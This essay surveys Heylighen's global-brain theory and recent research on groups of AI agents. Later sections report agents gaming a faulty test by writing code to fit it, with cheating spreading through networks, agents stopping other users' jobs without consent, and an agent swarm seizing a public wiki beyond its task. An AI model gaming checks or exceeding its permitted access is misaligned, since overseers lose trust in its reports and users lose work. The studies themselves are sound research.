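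At the start, the top links from "mind" were "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices, they were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The words in the second network formed nine recognisable groups, including one for time and one for movement. The groups in the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent. At least six of the twenty strongest links had gained strength from transitivity or symmetry before people began choosing them directly.

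In the first run, nearly everybody ended up in the same cluster of popular words, so the links from less popular words had little chance to improve. Symmetry reduced this effect by creating ways out of the cluster. Visitors were also more likely to choose words near the top of the list, so words that rose early gained a further advantage. Bollen and Heylighen mostly judged the groups by whether they looked sensible, and didn't compare them with associations that people had given without seeing a list. The experiment is decent evidence that a network can absorb what its users already know. It is also an example of collective capability, since no visitor organised the whole network, but a modest one, because the task was much easier than a problem nobody had been able to solve.

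The next stage was thinking, which Heylighen and Bollen illustrated with an owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror. The owner's search would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and might find a document about animals that like touching glass. Search engines now routinely find pages that match a query's meaning but not its words, though they rely largely on neural networks trained on text.

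Nobody applied the three rules to the web as a whole. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen saw a similar process in Google's PageRank, which ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. People who add links for their own reasons thereby help strangers find useful pages. Once those rankings were worth money, some people built networks of worthless sites to push their own pages up, free riding on everybody else's honest links. Google had to keep changing its methods to catch them.

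### How Wikipedia coordinates strangers

Heylighen calls this kind of indirect cooperation stigmergy, in which traces left in a shared medium prompt others to continue the work. Biologists first described it in termites, but ants also use it. An ant that finds food leaves a scent on its way home, other ants follow the scent and add to it, and a trail forms without any ant planning it.

Heylighen's favourite human example is Wikipedia. One person writes two sentences about a village church. A second person notices that the date is missing and adds it, and a third corrects the date and links to the architect. They don't need to message each other, because each can see from the unfinished page what to do next. Unlike ants, which choose among existing trails, Wikipedia's editors produce something new. Heylighen compares this to a person thinking through a problem by writing notes and rereading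 them.

Heylighen wrote that this works without hierarchical control or even direct communication. That is true of many small edits but not of Wikipedia as a whole. Editors argue on discussion pages, administrators block vandals, and an elected committee settles the worst disputes. In 2013 Aaron Halfaker and colleagues found that the number of active editors had been falling since 2007, partly because the people and programs guarding against vandalism also rejected well-meaning newcomers.

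Heylighen also argued that sharing knowledge removes any incentive to free-ride, because a reader takes nothing away from other readers. This is nearly right for ordinary readers, but servers cost money. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots generated 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic, and that programs collecting material for AI models had greatly increased the load.

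### The Global Brain Institute

Heylighen and his colleagues founded the Global Brain Institute in Brussels in January 2012. It belongs to CLEA, the university research centre he directs, and a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation paid for it. The institute's main model is "challenge propagation". A challenge is any situation that gives someone a reason to act, whether a problem or an opportunity. Each person or program deals with the part it can handle and passes on the rest. For example, a farmer might post a photograph of a diseased leaf, a botanist might identify the fungus, and a chemist might suggest a treatment. Connections that lead to good results grow stronger, so later challenges reach the right people sooner.

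The model usefully combines the learning web with stigmergy, but to simulate it, the modeller has to define success. That is easy for a diseased leaf and much harder for a dispute over immigration, where a solution for one person can be a problem for another. CLEA's selected publications include a 2013 framework for modelling challenge propagation by David Weinbaum, but none of the titles mentions a simulation result. Most of the publications are theories, forecasts and histories, and the newest is a 2020 book by Cadell Last. Heylighen still describes the global brain as his main idea about the future of the information society, but he now also works on the origin of goals and a theory of consciousness.

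### Three predictions, nearly twenty years later

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen expected most of his predicted developments within ten to twenty years, or by 2027. He wrote that one failed prediction should only make people think harder, but several would be enough reason to abandon the model.

Heylighen predicted an automated distribution network, the superorganism's equivalent of blood vessels. Robots would load containers, which would travel through tunnels under the streets to people's basements and carry the rubbish away afterwards. No city has built such a network. Amazon said in 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses. Drones and driverless vehicles make some deliveries, but people still bring most parcels to the door.

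His prediction of a computer immune system was more accurate. He expected software to recognise intruders by telling what belongs in a system from what doesn't, as white blood cells do. Security companies now sell programs that learn how a network normally behaves and isolate machines that act strangely. One company, Darktrace, called its product the Enterprise Immune System. But these competing products protect paying customers, and the world has no shared defence. Security software can also harm the machines it protects, much as an immune system can attack its own body. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

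The third prediction was a global consensus on values and standards. Heylighen argued that constant communication would bring people's values and standards closer together, and that all cultures already value things like health, honesty and freedom. Technical standards have spread almost everywhere. But in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. The internet spread during that period, so communication isn't enough to produce agreement.

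The missing tunnels are weak evidence about whether society resembles an organism. His failed prediction about values is a bigger problem for the theory, because Heylighen relied on agreement to stop the world from splitting into rival superorganisms. He also thought that countries that cut themselves off would fall behind and have to open up again, but China blocks many foreign websites and has still become one of the world's leading technological powers.

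### Would a global brain crush individuality?

In his essay *Digital Maoism* (2006), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the belief that an online crowd is wiser than its members. He complained that Wikipedia hides its authors' voices and personalities, and that sites which only rank other sites take readers even further from anyone who has thought about the subject. He accepted that crowds are good at some tasks where somebody else has chosen the question and the answer is a single number, such as a price. But he thought they were bad at creative work and judgement, and reminded readers that faith in the collective had led to disaster under both the far left and the far right.

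Heylighen answers this kind of objection by arguing that a uniform global brain would be stupid. He relies on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, according to which a system needs a wide enough range of responses to match the problems it faces. Even ants find food more efficiently if some of them wander off the trail. He thinks the Soviet Union was a poor superorganism because its planners ignored feedback and couldn't work out how many shoes people needed. He compares the rules of a global society to traffic laws, which take away the freedom to drive on either side of the road but let people drive almost anywhere.

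This is a good argument that a global brain would work better with free and varied members, but it doesn't show that a global brain would have them. A government or company that controls part of the network may gain more from obedience than from variety. Heylighen's reply also conflicts with his answer to free riders, which relied on the majority bringing a minority of one into line. That pressure also acts on a dissenter with a better idea. He could say that people should agree on rules and differ in their ideas, but he would need a mechanism that enforces the rules without suppressing the ideas.

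Surveillance is a more serious problem for him. He argued that people who manage themselves well need less monitoring, but a learning web has to record what its users read and in what order. Heylighen and Bollen also imagined software that would learn people's wishes by watching them, and eventually implants that would connect their brains to the web. They asked whether people would agree to join "a system they only partially control", and thought the benefits would be too good to refuse. They were right that people would join, but in 2024 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that large social media and video companies had carried out vast surveillance of their users, mainly to make money from advertising. In 2025 Freedom House, which monitors political rights, found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row.

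Online platforms have also tested the idea that a network can learn what people want from what they do. Bollen and Heylighen had suggested strengthening a link only if the reader stayed on the page long enough. In 2012 YouTube similarly began favouring videos that people watched for longer. But people often look longest at things they would rather not see. Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's ranking system showed people more angry posts attacking their political opponents than a chronological feed did, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. In another 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content people saw on X, as Twitter was by then called. After ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a hundred-point scale, a small effect that is far from erasing anyone's individuality.

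The evidence on diversity supports Heylighen more. In 2019 Feng Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles tended to be better when their editors had a wider mix of political views. X's Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts, also uses disagreement. It shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so a majority can't publish a note by outvoting everyone else. This is the kind of collective intelligence Heylighen hoped for, but it depends on a rule that engineers designed.

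## What does the idea mean for a future with many AI systems?

In a 1993 essay on the coming "singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might reach it alone, biologists might improve the human brain, people might join their minds closely to machines, or a large computer network and its users might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. He thought people badly underestimated the internet, and gave the example of system administrators who could keep their machines running only with help from the "group mind" of Usenet, an early set of online discussion groups. This help is an example of collective capability, but "waking up" also suggests agency and consciousness.

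The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the same route in *Superintelligence* (2014). He raised the objection that machine intelligence is hard to build even on purpose, so it is unlikely to appear by accident. He found it more plausible that years of improvements to search, protocols and software agents would leave the internet one ingredient short of superintelligence, until somebody added it. Bostrom also asked who would hold power afterwards. One possibility is a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, such as a world government or one dominant AI. Another is a multipolar future, in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. A global brain could exist in either, since a network can solve hard problems without anybody in charge.

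Heylighen argued in 2012 that a stand-alone superintelligence was unlikely. Intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world, he wrote, so a computer improving itself in isolation would be like a brain in a vat, and superhuman intelligence could only come from a network of people and machines. He was partly right. Language models learned from text that millions of people wrote, and AI agents, which use tools and take actions to carry out tasks, depend on the web and on the results of their actions. But one company can own a model with all these connections, so his argument is much weaker against a well-connected superintelligence with a single owner than against an isolated one.

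### General intelligence from a patchwork

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the network route more precisely. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. A patchwork AGI is general intelligence that first appears in a group of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone.

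Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D can run code, so it analyses the trends, and Agent A summarises the results.

They expect such groups to form because the best models are too expensive for most jobs. Businesses will buy cheap specialists that are good enough, and shared communication standards will let those specialists find and hire one another. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work. People might also be part of the system, doing small specialised jobs for agents that set the objectives.

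Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs that a patchwork AGI has arrived:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that none of their members can solve, across enough different fields to count as general.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can manage keep getting harder, and new combinations of agents keep producing new abilities.
- Some agents settle into stable, busy clusters that work as lasting "intelligence cores".

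Developers mostly test one model at a time, and these tests could miss a patchwork AGI. Agent C and the other three agents would each fail an exam in financial analysis if they took it alone. Testing models alone can also miss how they behave together. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual language models, create new ones or reverse a model's preferences. They also found that these effects don't grow steadily with group size.

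All the proposed signs concern collective capability. Tomašev and colleagues also mention that a group might have motives distinct from those of its members, as some philosophers think corporations do. But a network could show every proposed sign without having such motives.

The hypothesis is already outdated in one respect, because single AI models can now complete much longer tasks. In December 2025 the paper proposing it stated that most models managed only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Both figures refer to tasks that a model completes half the time. One agent with a search tool, a document reader and the ability to run code can now write the financial report by itself.

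This does weaken the case. If a single model becomes generally intelligent first, the patchwork hypothesis is false. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites earlier research in which one agent often did as well as a team of similar agents, and in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks with many successive steps. But the argument from cost still holds, because a cheap specialist costs less than a general model. Some problems also seem to benefit from many agents working together. OpenAI used a large number of them to produce its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Strong agents will also still interact, so somebody will need to understand how they behave in groups even if each is generally intelligent.

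### A society with no single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect intelligence to come from groups, but they expect it to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind", as eight billion people work with what may eventually be trillions of AI agents. They think human intelligence was always social. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy, and the accounting system was in that sense more intelligent than he was.

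They find the same pattern inside individual models. When developers reward a reasoning model only for correct answers, it starts to produce something like a debate, questioning and checking its reasoning from different perspectives. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three other researchers found that amplifying this debate made the models more accurate. Making agents safe would therefore depend less on correcting each one, as a parent corrects a child, and more on building institutions for them. A court, for example, works because the judge, lawyer and jury have clear roles, whoever fills them.

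This is a sensible programme, but Evans and colleagues state their prediction more confidently than their arguments justify. They call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong", partly because earlier leaps in intelligence were social. They also appeal to the major transitions of evolution, but Heylighen used one of those, the joining of cells into animals, to argue for a superorganism. The debates inside models don't support the prediction much either, since one company can own a model that contains such debates.

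### When does a group of agents act as one?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether a group of agents can become more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. They couldn't talk, didn't know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

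Agents do worse in this game when they act alike. If ten agents all choose the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can't reach 63. They succeed if, for example, seven of them choose 6 and three choose 7. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received personas with occupations, personalities and values. In the third, they received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

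One of his measures, a relative of phi, compares the whole with its parts:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is how far the group's total was from the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. I(A; B) is the number of bits of information that A provides about B. S is positive if the group's error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides on its own.

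The typical score was above zero in all three conditions, even among groups whose guesses only swung between too high and too low. Riedl therefore also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The result was roughly zero with the rules alone and with personas, and clearly positive only when agents also had to think about the others. Those agents settled into the most distinct roles, with some regularly guessing lower than others. Riedl concluded that these groups had become integrated and goal-directed.

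They weren't significantly more successful, however. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the first test at the usual 5 per cent threshold, no more than chance would produce. That result therefore depends on pooling hundreds of groups. Riedl didn't try to show that groups beat one agent, and in this game they probably wouldn't, since a single player could find the number by repeatedly halving the range. Riedl also chose the goal and gave it to every member, so the groups show coordination rather than collective agency.

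Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this kind of test should be a general standard. They would call a group's behaviour emergent only if its members together carry information about the outcome that isn't available from them separately. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about the word, because a claim of emergence could then be shown to be wrong. But the full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more members, so researchers analyse pairs and triplets instead.

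SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, comes closer to Heylighen's picture. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes how hundreds of initially identical agents, each seeing only its surroundings, gathered materials, built devices and wrote programs to control them. The researchers then removed the agents and tested whether the devices still worked under disturbances that the agents had never met. Without being told to specialise, some agents had become explorers and others builders, caretakers or coordinators. Most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device, rather than through messages, a good example of stigmergy.

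Pal, Wang and Buehler compared this society's results with the best results from agents that searched separately. The society produced a broader and more resilient range of technology, but the separate agents remained competitive at finding the single best device. They call this a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted by the education researcher Stephen Downes, 2026). They report that the mature society consisted of local neighbourhoods linked by a few members, rather than one synchronised collective or a set of independent agents. These results are fairly strong evidence for collective capability, and the society's structure looks more like the city that Evans and colleagues expect than like a brain.

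### Results that nobody wants

Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in AI agents being copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have different goals. But copies may also make the same choice when they need to make different ones. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents chose routes after receiving the same traffic warning. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared services that could complete eight jobs, and often left some capacity unused. They wasted less when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, presumably because the different numbers kept them from all making the same choice.

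Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce, and compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
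|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a release | Value of accepted changes, compared with the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that made the booking, but in a third to a half of cases that agent booked before receiving it.

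Larger teams also did less. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. No agent seems to have taken responsibility for deciding whose work mattered most. This isn't quite free riding, because the idle agents' users gained nothing from the inactivity.

Bad behaviour can also spread through a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to cheat by writing code to fit the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Seven per cent of the agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. When an AI reviewer had rejected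 nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

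The shared record strongly influenced what the agents did. Heylighen anticipated this when he wrote that, as a shared medium becomes more reliable and extensive, it eventually makes more sense to say that the medium directs the agents than that the agents direct the medium. But a record can direct people or machines without wanting anything, just as a misprinted timetable can send passengers to the station at the wrong time.

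Nothing in these networks suggests collective agency. Cheating spread because each agent copied what appeared to work. If a network had been pursuing cheating as a goal, it should have continued when conditions changed, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

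A multipolar future could go badly in the same way. A crowd of agents can waste a budget, block a road or spread a bad habit even if the crowd is not itself an agent and none of its members wants that result. There would be no ruler to bargain with or switch off. But a crowd with no goal of its own won't look for a way round new rules. Clearer booking instructions raised the Claude Opus 5 clinic teams' score from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's. Blocking a group order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of the failed runs, compared with 46 per cent when Paliskara and colleagues just ran them again.

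The members may still resist, because they and their owners do have goals. In the budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Somebody also has to be able to change the rules. A clinic can instruct every agent that books its appointments, but nobody has that authority over all the agents in the world.

### Who was steering Moltbook?

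One could object that we can learn little about a global brain from today's groups of AI agents, because people design and steer them. The best-known case is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism. Some observers took this as a sign that machine minds were organising themselves.

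Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind most of the agents activated them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give more than 1. He classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and took scores above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting the agent.

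By this test, 15 per cent of the agents were autonomous, 55 per cent were under human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li traced six of the site's most famous themes to their first appearance, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, which he thinks one person controlled, wrote about a third of the comments he had collected by early February. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

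Li's percentages are rough. He had no confirmed examples of either kind of agent to check his method against, and he had to leave out the 82 per cent of accounts with fewer than five posts. His main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which people had to reconnect their agents, but he gives conflicting accounts of which kind came back first. The origins of the famous posts are a stronger reason than these percentages to doubt that Moltbook's agents invented a religion by themselves.

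In *Autoreflection*, however, Lewis (2026) argues that the activity of three Moltbook agents rules out a human operator writing their posts. The agents described their own memory files and limits, reasoned about them and changed how they worked as a result. Lewis explains this behavior without assuming that the agents had selves or experiences.

Agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could store files in a workspace, but nobody told them that other agents were using it. One model's agents coordinated through it in 50 of 50 trials. When the experimenters removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the number fell to 1 in 50. So a designer can cause or prevent coordination without meaning to.

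Design doesn't rule out collective agency either. People design companies, yet a company may come to pursue something that none of its founders wanted. A group would count as a collective agent if it kept to a goal when its designers and members wanted something else. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents working on a security task took over a public German wiki. This incident, which Paliskara and colleagues mention, is more worrying than Moltbook, but it doesn't meet that standard. The agents used methods no one had intended, but they were still pursuing the task that people had set them.

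The agents on Moltbook formed a much looser group. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1 per cent of the time. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), the agents hardly adapted to feedback, direct contact didn't make them more alike, and none of them had a lasting influence over the others.
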